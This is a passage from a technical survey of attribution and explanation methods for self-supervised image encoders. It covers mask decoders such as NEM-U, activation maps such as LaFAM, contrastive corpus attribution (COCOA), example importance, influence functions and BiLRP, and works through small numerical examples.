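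Without the last term, the decoder could get a low loss by dimming the whole image instead of selecting part of it. Cosine similarity ignores length, so dimming the image to a tenth of its brightness might barely change the embedding's direction. If the direction doesn't change at all, a and b are both 1 and the mask's size is only 0.1. With λ₁ = 1.5 and λ₂ = 1, the values used in the experiments, the first two terms add up to −1.4. A proper mask that keeps a fifth of the image, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, gets −1.15, which is worse. Adding ab changes the totals to −0.4 for dimming and −0.7 for the proper mask, so the proper mask now has the lower loss.

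The last term in the paper's printed formula has the opposite sign, −ab, because the paper defines both distances as negative cosines and the two minus signs cancel. This would favour the dimmed picture, which scores −2.4 against −1.6. The published masks are not uniformly grey, so the training code probably uses the intended sign.

Training needs no labels. Møller and colleagues ran ten passes over 2,501 images from Pascal VOC or 10,000 from COCO, two collections of everyday photographs. They chose λ₁ and λ₂ by inspecting masks and picking values that made them sparse and coherent for every encoder. Mask size therefore depends partly on what the researchers found readable.

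### What the speed costs

On the same graphics card, NEM-U took 0.002 seconds per image and RELAX took 2.048 seconds. The plain gradient of the inner product took 0.007 seconds because it needs a backward pass through the encoder, which is larger than NEM-U's decoder.

These times exclude training. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, report that training a closely related decoder for a ResNet-50 on 10,000 images took 335 seconds. If NEM-U takes about as long to train, its total time, including training, falls below RELAX's after about 160 images and below the plain gradient's after about 67,000. Speed alone is therefore a reason to choose NEM-U over RELAX, but rarely over the gradient.

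A trained decoder also predicts which mask should work for an image without testing it on that image. The user can check the prediction with one more pass through the encoder, by comparing the masked image's embedding with the original's. This is an advantage over a heat map, which has no such direct test.

The masks also depend on the images used to train the decoder. For the same SimCLR encoder, the average mask value was 0.21 with a decoder trained on VOC and 0.06 with one trained on COCO. The test images also differed, and COCO tends to have smaller objects, so the training set may not account for the whole gap. Anyone comparing two encoders should still at least train both decoders on the same images.

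Even a mask that passes the check shows only that the kept pixels are enough to approximate the embedding, and the encoder may not need them. For SimCLR on VOC, the kept part had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original, while the hidden part had 0.93. Removing the highlighted region therefore still left a similar embedding on average, partly because the hidden part was much larger. For DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, the kept part scored 0.93 and the hidden part 0.68.

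NEM-U also does not rank the pixels by importance. Its loss rewards a good set of pixels, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.9 is not necessarily more important than one at 0.6. Møller and colleagues see some merit in this, because a single pixel means little by itself. It becomes a problem when a user wants the most important 5% of an image and the mask covers 20%.

### From a set of pixels to a ranking

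The 2026 paper addresses this with Ra-NEM, which doesn't need the constants λ₁ and λ₂. For each training image, the program draws several random numbers k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels, and replaces the others with black, blur or noise. The decoder learns to preserve the network's output at every k, so it must rank the pixels by how much they help preserve that output. A hard cut-off has no useful gradient, so the program adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off when it updates the decoder.

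Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image on average, after 700 seconds of training for a ResNet-50 and 913 for a vision transformer. Its definition also covers embeddings, with similarity in place of a class score, but Møller and colleagues tested it only on classifiers trained with labels. They concede that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts each map instead of optimising it separately.

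They also randomized the weights of the network being explained and found that the maps changed almost completely, which they take as evidence that the decoder had not simply learned to outline objects. Unless they retrained the decoder, this is weak evidence, because a decoder that had learned only to outline objects would also fail when given random features.

Another successor, *NEMt* (Møller, Amiri and colleagues, 2025), went back to using labels. It added target labels to the loss because doctors often need an explanation for one particular disease, which a mask for the whole embedding cannot give.

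### What an averaged activation map explains

LaFAM requires no training. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 numbers, for an image of the usual size. Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, average the channels at each grid position p:

$$M(p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k(p)$$

Here A_k(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and K is the number of channels. The program then rescales the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. The method takes one forward pass, and its only setting is the choice of layer. In their comparison, Karjauv and Albayrak gave RELAX 2,048 masks per image.

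The formula does not mention the embedding, but for a ResNet the two are closely connected. The embedding h, written f(x) below, is the spatial average of the same layer. With P positions, its coordinates are

$$f_k(x)=\frac1P\sum_p A_k(p)$$

Adding up the LaFAM map before rescaling therefore gives

$$\sum_p M(p)=\frac{P}{K}\sum_k f_k(x)$$

LaFAM shows how much each position contributes to the sum of the embedding's coordinates, up to a constant factor. It is equivalent to Grad-CAM with that sum as the class score, because every channel then gets the same weight. Averaged gradients explain the same sum, also up to a constant, but neither SimCLR's loss nor a cosine search uses it.

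Weighting each channel by its value in the embedding gives a different map:

$$V(p)=\frac1P\sum_k f_k(x)\,A_k(p),\qquad \sum_p V(p)=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$$

This is Grad-CAM applied to the inner product from the previous section. It takes no more compute than LaFAM and gives more weight to positions whose activations point in the same direction as the embedding.

The maps can conflict even in a layer with two channels and two positions. Suppose the activations are (8, 0) at the bird and (4, 6) at the reeds. The embedding is their average, (6, 3).

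| | Bird | Reeds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaFAM before rescaling | 4 | 5 | 9 = 6 + 3 |
| Channels weighted by the embedding | 24 | 21 | 45 = 6² + 3² |
| LaFAM after rescaling | 0 | 1 | no fixed meaning |

LaFAM highlights the reeds more than the bird, while the weighted map highlights the bird more. Setting the reeds' activations to zero lowers the cosine similarity with the original to 0.89, and setting the bird's to zero lowers it to 0.87, so by this measure the bird matters slightly more here, as in the weighted map. LaFAM's rescaling shows a similarly small difference as black against white.

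Both maps divide their totals exactly among grid positions, but not among pixels. Each position in the last layer combines information from a large part of the image, so a bright cell over the bird may be partly due to the reeds around it. Karjauv and Albayrak acknowledge the low resolution and suggest using layer-wise relevance propagation to carry the values back to earlier layers.

### Does the map show every learned concept?

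If the bird's activations in the example change from (8, 0) to (0, 8), the LaFAM map stays the same, but the embedding moves from (6, 3) to (2, 7). The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is only 0.68, so a search engine could return quite different pictures for them.

Karjauv and Albayrak would probably not regard this as a fault. They argue that LaFAM can reveal all learned concepts at once, including unlabelled ones, because it doesn't target a particular output. In photographs with two distinct objects, their maps highlight both, whereas Grad-CAM tends to highlight the one that matches the predicted class. When a classifier mislabels an image, LaFAM can still highlight the correct object, which suggests that the network detected it but gave another class a higher score.

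This is a good argument for using LaFAM as a first look at where the encoder responds, but a much weaker argument that LaFAM explains the embedding. Karjauv and Albayrak treat non-negative activations as positive contributions to the output, although whether an activation contributes depends on which direction in embedding space matters. *SAP-ViT* (2026) likewise notes that, in a classifier that adds up weighted image patches, a patch's contribution to a class depends on the patch's vector and the classifier's weights as well as the patch's own weight.

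"All learned concepts" is also an overstatement, because the map averages over 2,048 channels. A concept encoded in 20 weakly active channels would almost vanish in that average, even if those channels distinguish one species from another. Nor can the map show whether two bright regions activate the same channels or different ones.

### Vision transformers

The derivation above fails for many newer encoders. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. Attention passes information between tokens by giving each one a weighted mixture of the others. Many models add a class token to summarize the image. Wickstrøm and colleagues used this token as the embedding when they tested REPEAT on a transformer.

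An activation map can still be drawn by dropping the class token and arranging the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes. But in the last layer, the class token attends to the patch tokens from the previous layer. The final patch tokens do not feed into it, so averaging them does not split the embedding into contributions from each patch.

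LaFAM's formula also has a problem with vision transformers, which commonly end with layer normalisation. This subtracts from each token the average of its own coordinates, so the average that LaFAM takes would be zero at every patch before the learned scale is applied. Any pattern in the map would come from that scale.

*TraceCLIP* (2026) offers a better starting point. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, it splits an attention layer's contribution to the class token into one vector per patch. TraceCLIP compares these vectors with text, but one could also take their inner products with the image's own embedding. That would be the counterpart of the weighted map, but would cover only one layer's contribution.

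*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) instead carries relevance backward through the entire transformer. It splits common transformer designs into four kinds of operation and gives each a rule that approximately preserves total relevance. For a self-supervised encoder, it starts from the cosine between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image. Relevance for a cosine would normally sum to zero, because lengthening an embedding does not change the cosine. HiLRP therefore treats the lengths in the denominator as constants, in effect explaining an inner product divided by a fixed number. The method needs only one backward pass and, unlike LaFAM, does not depend on a final grid of features.

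### Other weights for the channels

*CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) describes activation maps for convolutional encoders as weighted sums of channels, so a method only has to choose the weights. EigenCAM, an earlier method, uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest pattern in the image's activations and takes the weights from that pattern. In the two-position example, without subtracting averages first, the weights are about (0.92, 0.40). These are close to the embedding's direction, (0.89, 0.45), so EigenCAM would also favour the bird.

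Bouayed and colleagues replace that decomposition with a Tucker decomposition, which keeps the height and width of the grid separate. On five self-supervised networks, masking images with the resulting maps changed the embeddings less than masking them with EigenCAM's maps. Their explanation for this is doubtful, because with the full-sized matrices in their equations, both decompositions yield the same leading channel weights. The gain probably comes from another difference, such as taking absolute values in the final map.

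Bouayed and colleagues' pictures do support part of the case for label-free maps. In a photograph of a gymnast, the maps for a classifier highlighted the gymnast and the balance beam, while those for a self-supervised network also highlighted the crowd. They suggest that the crowd helps such a network tell this image from others. A map based on one image's activations cannot test this, because it does not compare the image with others. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison. It weights the channels according to how the image's embedding differs from those of a reference group, with less weight on directions in which the group itself varies widely.

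## Comparing the image with a reference set

Suppose a search for pictures of empty marshland also returns a photograph of a heron among reeds. The user wants to know what this photograph has in common with the marshland pictures, but a self-similarity map cannot show that.

Lin and colleagues designed COCOA (Contrastive Corpus Attribution) to explain why a photograph resembles a group of images. The user chooses this group, called the corpus, and a second group, called the foil, to contrast with it. The resulting map shows which pixels make the photograph more like the corpus than like the foil.

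Lin and colleagues have two objections to self-similarity. First, it answers only one question, when a user might also ask why a picture resembles pictures of dogs, or how a rotated copy still resembles the original. Second, it doesn't specify which direction of change in the embedding matters. Hiding part of an image can move its embedding anywhere, including into regions where no real photograph would land. A pixel can then score highly for keeping the embedding out of those regions, even if it doesn't help distinguish this photograph from others. Using real images as a foil specifies which differences count. Lin and colleagues also cite work in philosophy and psychology on how people tend to explain why one thing happened rather than another, leaving out whatever the two cases share.

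### A class score built from examples

COCOA's explanation target is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

$$\gamma(x')=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'),f(c)\big)-\frac1m\sum_{v\in F}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'),f(v)\big)$$

Here C is the corpus, F is a foil of m images, and x′ is the altered copy, the only part that varies. The formula seems to require many comparisons for every copy, but it simplifies. Let u(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖ be the embedding scaled to length 1. The cosine of two embeddings is the dot product of their scaled versions, so u(x′) appears in every term and can move outside both sums:

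$$\gamma(x')=u(x')^\top(\mu_C-\mu_F)$$

The vectors μ_C and μ_F are the average scaled embeddings of the corpus and the foil. The program computes their difference, d = μ_C − μ_F, once. Scoring a copy then takes one encoder pass and one dot product, much as with a classifier.

The vector d does the job of the weights w in a classifier's score wᵀh + b. A classifier learns w from many labelled images, while COCOA gets d by subtracting two averages. The result is still a kind of classification, because γ measures which average is closer:

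$$\lVert u-\mu_F\rVert^2-\lVert u-\mu_C\rVert^2=2\,u^\top(\mu_C-\mu_F)+\text{constant}$$

This is the rule of a nearest-mean classifier, which ignores how much the images within each group vary. A linear probe can learn to give less weight to directions with a lot of irrelevant variation, but COCOA needs no training and works for any group of pictures the user can collect. Lin and colleagues note that this is useful even for networks trained with labels, since a classifier trained on ten classes has no score for an eleventh. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) also develops class-specific maps for contrastive encoders, but only for those trained with labels.

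All the standard attribution methods apply to γ unmodified, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP keep their completeness. Plain gradients work too, because γ has its maximum at the original image only if the image's embedding points exactly along d. Cosine self-similarity always has its maximum there, so its gradient is zero.

### A different foil gives a different map

As an example, suppose an encoder has two coordinates, one for birds and one for reeds. In the photograph to be explained, the bird contributes (4, 0) and the reeds contribute (0, 3), so the embedding is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. The corpus is a single picture of a heron in thicker reeds, with a scaled embedding of (0.6, 0.8). One possible foil is a set of pictures of empty marshes, all with embedding (0, 1), and another is a set of pictures of birds against open sky, all with embedding (1, 0).

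| Foil | Full photograph | Bird hidden | Reeds hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Empty marshes | 0.36 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Birds against sky | 0.16 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

Without a foil, hiding the reeds lowers the score by 0.36 and hiding the bird lowers it by 0.16, so the reeds seem more important. With empty marshes as the foil, d is (0.6, −0.2). Hiding the bird lowers the score by 0.56, while hiding the reeds raises it by 0.24. With birds against sky as the foil, d is (−0.4, 0.8). Hiding the reeds lowers the score by 0.56, while hiding the bird raises it by 0.64.

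The photograph, the encoder and the corpus are the same in every row. Both maps are correct, because the bird distinguishes this picture of a heron in a marsh from an empty marsh, and the reeds distinguish it from a bird in the sky.

The example also shows that a region can reduce the resemblance, and a user should be able to see this on the map. Integrated Gradients gives such a region a negative value, but with RISE the user has to compare the region's value with the map's average instead of with zero.

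### How many images to compare with

Lin and colleagues usually drew the foil at random from the encoder's training images, to stand for images in general. A random sample introduces error, and the inequality that Wickstrøm and colleagues used for the number of masks also gives the number of foil images needed to limit it. Keeping the error in one image's score below 0.05 with a probability of 0.99 takes 1,060 images, and Lin and colleagues used 1,500. The figure of 1,060 assumes cosines between 0 and 1, which holds for h. The projected vector z can have negative coordinates, which doubles the range of the cosine and quadruples the number of images needed to about 4,240.

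An error of 0.05 would be a serious problem for SimSiam, whose scores in the removal tests averaged less than 0.07. The actual error must be much smaller, because varying the foil set from 100 to 5,000 images made no apparent difference to the results. One reason is that every masked copy is compared with the same foil images, so part of the error shifts all the scores together and leaves the pattern of the map unchanged. If the user chooses specific foil images instead of sampling them, there is no sampling error, because the question is about those images only.

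The corpus can be smaller. Lin and colleagues tried corpora of 1 to 200 images. They found that even one image could work well and that results hardly changed above 20. But they drew each corpus from a single class, and for SimCLR they used ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. A more varied corpus might need more images.

It might also be better to split up a mixed corpus. Lin and colleagues prove that its score is the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by their sizes. If 80 of the pictures show herons in flight and 20 show herons wading, the flying herons get 80% of the weight. With a linear attribution method, the map for the whole corpus is the same weighted average of the maps for its parts, so it could blur together two different resemblances. Separate maps for the two groups would show both.

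### What survives SimCLR's alterations

SimCLR is trained to give altered copies of a photograph similar embeddings, but the loss doesn't show which parts of the photograph make them similar. Lin and colleagues used COCOA to identify those parts, explaining each altered copy with the original photograph as the only corpus image and 1,500 random ImageNet pictures as the foil. They tested alterations used in SimCLR's training, such as flipping, cropping, removing the colour and changing the colours, and two that are not, cutting out a patch and rotating the picture by 90 degrees. They then used a linear probe on the same encoder to predict the class of each copy.

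For a photograph of an English springer spaniel, COCOA highlighted the dog's face in the original and in every copy that the probe classified correctly. The probe labelled the rotated copy a llama, and COCOA highlighted the dog's body in that copy. For a French horn, COCOA highlighted the piping, except when the missing patch covered it. The probe then misclassified the image, and COCOA highlighted only the player's face. For a parachute, COCOA highlighted both the canopy and the person hanging from it in the correctly classified copies.

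Lin and colleagues conclude that the face, the piping and the combination of parachute and parachutist preserve the class. The spaniel is the most informative case. Its face was still visible after the rotation, but the resemblance to the original now came from other parts of the picture, as one would expect if the encoder had never learned to match an upright face with a sideways one. The horn is less informative, because the piping was no longer in the picture for any map to highlight. In all these cases the score measures only similarity to one photograph, so the connection to the class rests on how the maps and the probe's answers correspond in a handful of pictures.

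When the original photograph is compared with itself, the corpus part of γ is self-similarity, which has a gradient of zero, so a gradient map would depend entirely on the foil. Lin and colleagues used RISE, an attribution method whose masks change the image enough to avoid this problem.

### Captions as the corpus

CLIP gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a caption can replace the corpus. Lin and colleagues used "This is a photo of a P", where P could be any word. Their foil was either one other caption of the same form or a set of captions naming the other classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes.

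With one caption on each side, d is the difference between two text embeddings. The captions share their opening words, so the contribution of those words probably cancels to a large extent. The sign of γ also shows which caption CLIP would assign to the picture, so in this case COCOA explains a decision that CLIP can make.

Lin and colleagues used RISE with 20,000 masks and obtained maps that followed the caption. Depending on the caption, the maps highlighted the woman's face or the rocket in a photograph of an astronaut, and the bicycle or the car in a street scene. They also separated a bee from a flower, a dog from a cat and a mountain from the clouds. For most of these pictures, the self-similarity maps were scattered. In the mountain picture, the highest and lowest values were spread across both the mountain and the clouds.

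Lin and colleagues give only a few examples, which they chose themselves, but these show that the corpus can change the map, since the same picture gave different maps for "bicycle" and "car". SimCLR and SimSiam have no text encoder, so their users have to collect example pictures instead of using words.

### When the comparison misleads

This flexibility also makes the map easier to misread. Suppose a biologist collects pictures of herons, nearly all taken in reeds, and uses random ImageNet images as the foil. The direction d will then point partly towards reeds, and the map may highlight them. The reeds do make the photograph resemble the collected pictures, but this doesn't show that the encoder recognises herons by their surroundings, because COCOA was given only pictures, without the word "heron". Using pictures of empty marshes as the foil would remove most of this effect.

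A user could keep changing the foil until the map highlights the bird, then publish only that map. It would be safer to choose the corpus and foil before looking at any maps, or to show maps for several foils.

COCOA also cannot explain resemblance to a corpus if the encoder has learned nothing about what the corpus images have in common, a limitation that Lin and colleagues describe as fundamental. For instance, the plant encoder that Moummad and colleagues trained with blur may record too little about leaf veins to distinguish two vein patterns. The formula's output does not reveal this failure, because the averages of two finite samples almost never coincide and d is therefore almost never zero.

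A rough calculation shows how large d can be by chance. Suppose two random images have an average cosine of 0.5, and the corpus is a random sample of n images with nothing particular in common. The expected squared length of d is then

$$0.5\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

With 1,500 foil images, the length is about 0.16 for a corpus of 20 images and 0.07 for a corpus of 100. A stretched colour scale would make this meaningless direction look as convincing as a real one.

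Lin and colleagues leave detecting such cases to future work. A simple check would be to hold some corpus and foil images out of the calculation of d and then compare their scores. If the held-out corpus images don't score higher than the foil images, the map isn't worth looking at. If they do, the encoder separates the two groups, although it may be using the background to do so.

### Letting the encoder choose the examples

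A user who does not know what to compare an image with can ask which reference images lie closest to it in embedding space. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this example importance. Each training image xₙ gets a weight cₙ for how well it accounts for the embedding of a new image x. With weighted nearest neighbours, the weights are

$$c_n=\begin{cases}\kappa\big(f(x_n),f(x)\big)&\text{if } x_n \text{ is among the } K \text{ nearest to } x\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

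where κ is a function that measures the closeness of two embeddings. SimplEx, an earlier method by Crabbé and others, instead looks for a mixture of training images that reproduces the embedding:

$$c=\arg\min_{c_n\ge0,\ \sum_n c_n=1}\Big\lVert f(x)-\sum_n c_n f(x_n)\Big\rVert$$

The two methods can choose entirely different images. Suppose the new photograph has the embedding (2, 2), and the training images are a bird against the sky at (3, 1), an empty marsh at (1, 3) and another heron in reeds at (2, 2.5). The nearest neighbour is the other heron, at a distance of 0.5. SimplEx gives that heron a weight of zero, because half the bird plus half the marsh equals (2, 2). It describes the photograph as a combination of things the encoder has seen separately, rather than by finding the most similar whole picture.

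With SimplEx, the user can also measure how far the closest mixture of training embeddings is from the new image's embedding. If the distance is large, the training images do not account for the new image, and the user should not rely on the weights. Rotating all the embeddings together does not change either method's weights, but the lengths of the embeddings do affect them, so for a cosine search it would make sense to scale the embeddings to length 1 first.

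### Do the chosen examples belong to the same class?

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested these methods using labels the encoders had never received. They used a SimCLR encoder for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, along with autoencoders for handwritten digits and heartbeat recordings. For each of 1,000 test examples, they ranked 1,000 training examples by importance. They then calculated what share of the most important examples had the same label as the test example, and did the same for the least important ones.

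For every method and encoder, the top examples matched much more often than the bottom ones. This confirms that the rankings contain information about the content of the pictures, but the test is easy to pass. The nearest-neighbour formula gives a weight of zero to every image outside the K nearest. If the program ranked images by that weight, the bottom group was an arbitrary selection of those images, and on CIFAR-10 roughly one in ten would match by chance.

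The check also tests the encoder and the ranking together, as Crabbé and van der Schaar acknowledge. Any encoder that places pictures of the same class close together will pass. The encoder would pass just as well with reference pictures it was never trained on, so the result does not show that the top examples influenced the embedding.

Example importance can still reveal differences between encoders. For the four digit encoders whose attribution maps Crabbé and van der Schaar compared, the correlations between example weights were only 0.06 to 0.12, much lower than those between the maps. The lowest, 0.06 and 0.07, were between the classifier and the encoders trained without labels. Unlike with the maps, labels seem to have made a difference here, by changing which digits the encoder places together. The correlations are low partly because nearest-neighbour weights are zero for most images,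 so two encoders can have a correlation near zero even if they arrange the digits in broadly similar ways.

### Similar images and influential images

A near neighbour is not necessarily a cause. *GUDA* (2026) makes this distinction for image generators, when asking which group of training images is responsible for a generated picture. Its baseline method averages the CLIP similarity between the picture and each group, which is the corpus part of COCOA's score. This average measures association and does not estimate what would happen without those training images. In the experiments, it could compete with other methods at ranking the groups but was usually worse at identifying the most responsible one.

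Influence functions address the causal question. They estimate how a trained network would differ if one training image had been missing, without retraining it. Let θ be the network's weights, L(x) the training loss for image x, N the number of training images, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing xₙ then changes the loss for x by approximately

$$\Delta L(x)\approx\frac1N\,\nabla_\theta L(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_n)$$

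The last factor is the effect xₙ had on the weights during training. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives the direction in which the weights would shift without that image, and the first factor converts this shift into a change in the loss for x. A positive result means that the loss would rise without xₙ, so training on xₙ had lowered it.

For autoencoders, Crabbé and van der Schaar apply this formula with the reconstruction loss and count only the encoder's weights. They see no obvious way to extend it to contrastive losses, because it assumes that each training image has its own loss term and that removing the image removes only that term. In SimCLR, however, a batch of 4,096 photographs has 8,192 loss terms, one for each view. Removing one photograph deletes the two terms for its views and changes the denominators of the other 8,190.

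These changes can be large. In the earlier example of SimCLR's loss, a view with negatives at cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 had a loss of about 0.70. Removing the negative at 0.8 would lower the loss to 0.18, while removing the one at 0.1 would lower it only to 0.60. A photograph can therefore considerably affect another that happened to be in the same batch, and the batches change with every pass through the data.

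SimSiam has no negatives, so each photograph has its own loss term, although batch normalisation makes that term depend on the other photographs in the batch. But the influence-function formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Because of the stop-gradient, SimSiam's updates do not follow the full gradient, and its loss is lowest at the collapsed solution, which training is meant to avoid. An influence function for SimSiam would therefore need a different justification.

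### Recent attempts at influence for contrastive losses

Deng, Tang and Ma (2025), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, avoid the need for separate loss terms. They compute the entire loss twice at the trained weights, once with image i and once without it, and use the difference:

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta\approx H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal L(\theta)-\mathcal L_{-i}(\theta)\big]$$

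In this formula, H is the Hessian of the total loss, not the average loss. If each image has its own term in the loss, the other images' terms cancel and the usual influence function remains. With a contrastive loss, the difference includes both the image's own terms and its effect as a negative in other images' terms.

No one has yet seriously tested the method on images. Deng and colleagues tried it on one contrastive model, which learned embeddings for the members of a small karate club from their social connections. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.407 with the results of actually removing a member and retraining. Two rounds of retraining with different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.419 with each other, so the estimates did about as well as this comparison could show. The method took 109 minutes and retraining took 204, but on other kinds of model the method was up to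 1,097 times faster than retraining. The derivation also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

The low agreement between two rounds of retraining is a problem for the whole approach. In an experiment on a small network in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), random variation between training runs almost hid the effect of removing a single example until the results were averaged over many runs. For an encoder trained on a million photographs, even measuring the true influence of one photograph would take an extremely large amount of computation.

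*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents ECIF, a method that calculates an example's two roles separately. One part estimates the effect of removing the example's own matching task. The other estimates the effect of removing the example from the denominators of the other tasks, using a linear approximation of the change in each loss.

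The correct slope of that line is the negative's share of the denominator. In the example above, this share is 0.41 for the negative with similarity 0.8 and 0.10 for the one with similarity 0.1, reasonably close to the true reductions of 0.52 and 0.11. The fraction is upside down throughout Xie and colleagues' 2024 preprint. This would give slopes of 2.5 and 10.0, so the less similar negative would seem four times as important as the more similar one. If the code follows the printed formula, its estimates of negative influence are unreliable.

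Xie and colleagues tested ECIF by fine-tuning CLIP. They removed 10% of the training pairs and compared the model ECIF estimated with one retrained without those pairs. On a collection of food photographs, the estimated model's accuracy was 84.87% and the retrained model's was 84.93%, and the estimate took about a tenth of the time. This match is weak evidence because accuracy hardly depended on which pairs were removed. The retrained model's accuracy was 84.80% without the supposedly most valuable pairs and 84.83% without the supposedly most harmful ones. Another test gave better evidence. They deliberately mislabelled part of a dataset, and the eight pairs that ECIF ranked as most suspicious were all mislabelled. None of these tests involved SimCLR.

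*Where Did Your Model Learn That?* (Harilal, Rege and colleagues, 2024) computes influence scores for SimCLR and two methods that use no negatives. It replaces the contrastive loss in the influence formula with the cosine distance between an image and a noisy copy of it, so each image has its own term again. The scores were very stable, with correlations above 0.96 between encoders trained from different random starts. Images with low scores were often near-duplicates. For SimCLR, two of the five lowest-scoring car pictures were copies of the same image. The highest-scoring images mostly showed objects on plain white or black backgrounds.

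These scores measure only an image's influence on itself. Harilal and colleagues leave influence on other images to future work, so the method cannot yet identify the training images behind a new embedding. For a simplified linear network, they prove the score is proportional to the squared distance the noise moves the embedding. The stable scores may therefore mainly show that different encoders are sensitive to noise on the same images.

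An alternative that takes less compute is to keep the encoder fixed and retrain only what comes after it. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studies encoders that recognise individual animals. It removes all the pictures of one animal at a time, refits the linear probe, and measures how much worse the probe becomes at predicting a biological trait. This shows exactly which animals the probe depends on, but doesn't measure their influence on the encoder's training.

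### From similar images to similar pixels

Even a correct list of neighbours or influential images does not show where in the images the similarity lies. If the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a heron in reeds is another heron in reeds, the encoder may have matched the birds, the reeds or the colour of the water. Looking at the two pictures is not enough to tell which, because people tend to notice the birds.

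Attribution maps can help interpret a neighbour. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe an ambiguous handwritten digit for which one autoencoder returned a poor match. The autoencoder's self-similarity map gave little weight to the loop at the bottom of the digit, which was the crucial part. The map covered only the new digit, so it did not show what in the training example corresponded to it.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, draw the map on the training image instead. They calculate a score for how much a training image helps or harms a particular prediction, then compute the gradient of that score with respect to the training image's pixels. For a training picture of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test picture showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog. They developed this method for classifiers trained with labels,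 and their score requires a loss for each image. For SimCLR, a simpler starting point is the cosine between the embeddings of the training and test pictures, which needs no training loss and depends on the pixels of both.

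## Explaining why two images are similar

SimCLR's training loss compares embeddings in pairs, and an image search ranks its results by the same kind of comparison. The natural output of such an encoder is therefore the similarity between two images. When a search returns an unwanted photograph, the user wants to know which parts of it resembled which parts of the query.

One option is to draw a separate map for each image. COCOA with a single corpus image and no foil produces one of these maps by holding one image fixed and dividing the similarity among the pixels of the other. Swapping the images gives the second map. The two maps show how much each region contributed to the similarity, but not which regions matched.

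Suppose two photographs each contain a heron and reeds, and each map gives half of the similarity to the heron and half to the reeds. The encoder may have matched heron with heron and reeds with reeds, or it may have matched each heron's thin neck with the upright stems in the other photograph. Every region has the same total similarity in both cases, so the maps are identical.

The missing information belongs to pairs of regions, because an inner product multiplies each number in one embedding by the corresponding number in the other. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) concludes that similarity models need second-order methods, which assign a value to each pair of features instead of each single feature. With one input held fixed, Integrated Gradients works as usual and its values still add up correctly, but each value is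 the total of all the matches that a pixel takes part in. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) states that Integrated Gradients does not apply to models that compare two embeddings, which is too strong.

### How BiLRP works

For a linear encoder, the values for pairs follow from multiplying out the inner product. If W is the encoder's weight matrix and Wᵢ is its column for pixel i, then

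$$\langle Wx,Wx'\rangle=\sum_{i,i'}\langle W_i,W_{i'}\rangle\,x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

A pair of pixels gets a high value if both are bright and the encoder maps them to similar directions. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) extends this to deep networks with BiLRP, which builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

BiLRP encodes both images and then takes the embedding one coordinate at a time. For coordinate m, it runs LRP backward from the coordinate's value to the pixels of the first image, which gives a map with values R_{im}. It does the same for the second image to get R′_{i′m}. It then multiplies every value in the first map by every value in the second and adds up the results over all coordinates:

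$$R_{ii'}=\sum_m R_{im}\,R'_{i'm}$$

The earlier three-pixel encoder, f(x) = (x₁, x₂ + x₃), shows the steps. Take the images x = (2, 1, 1) and x′ = (1, 2, 1), with embeddings (2, 2) and (1, 3). For the first coordinate, the maps are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). For the second, they are (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Multiplying and adding gives this matrix:

| | Pixel 1 of x′ | Pixel 2 of x′ | Pixel 3 of x′ | Total |
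|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 of x | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pixel 2 of x | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pixel 3 of x | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The entries sum to 8, the inner product of the embeddings. The totals on the right form the separate map for x, and those at the bottom form the one for x′. The matrix also shows that pixel 3 of x matched pixel 2 of x′, which neither map shows.

In a deep network, some inputs to a unit raise its value and others lower it, and LRP needs a rule for dividing the unit's share among them. BiLRP's rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing. If a unit receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, its value is 2. Dividing that 2 with γ = 0 gives the inputs 3 and −1. With γ = 0.5, the positive contribution counts as 4.5, so the inputs get about 2.57 and −0.57. A larger γ brings the negative shares closer to zero but keeps the same total.

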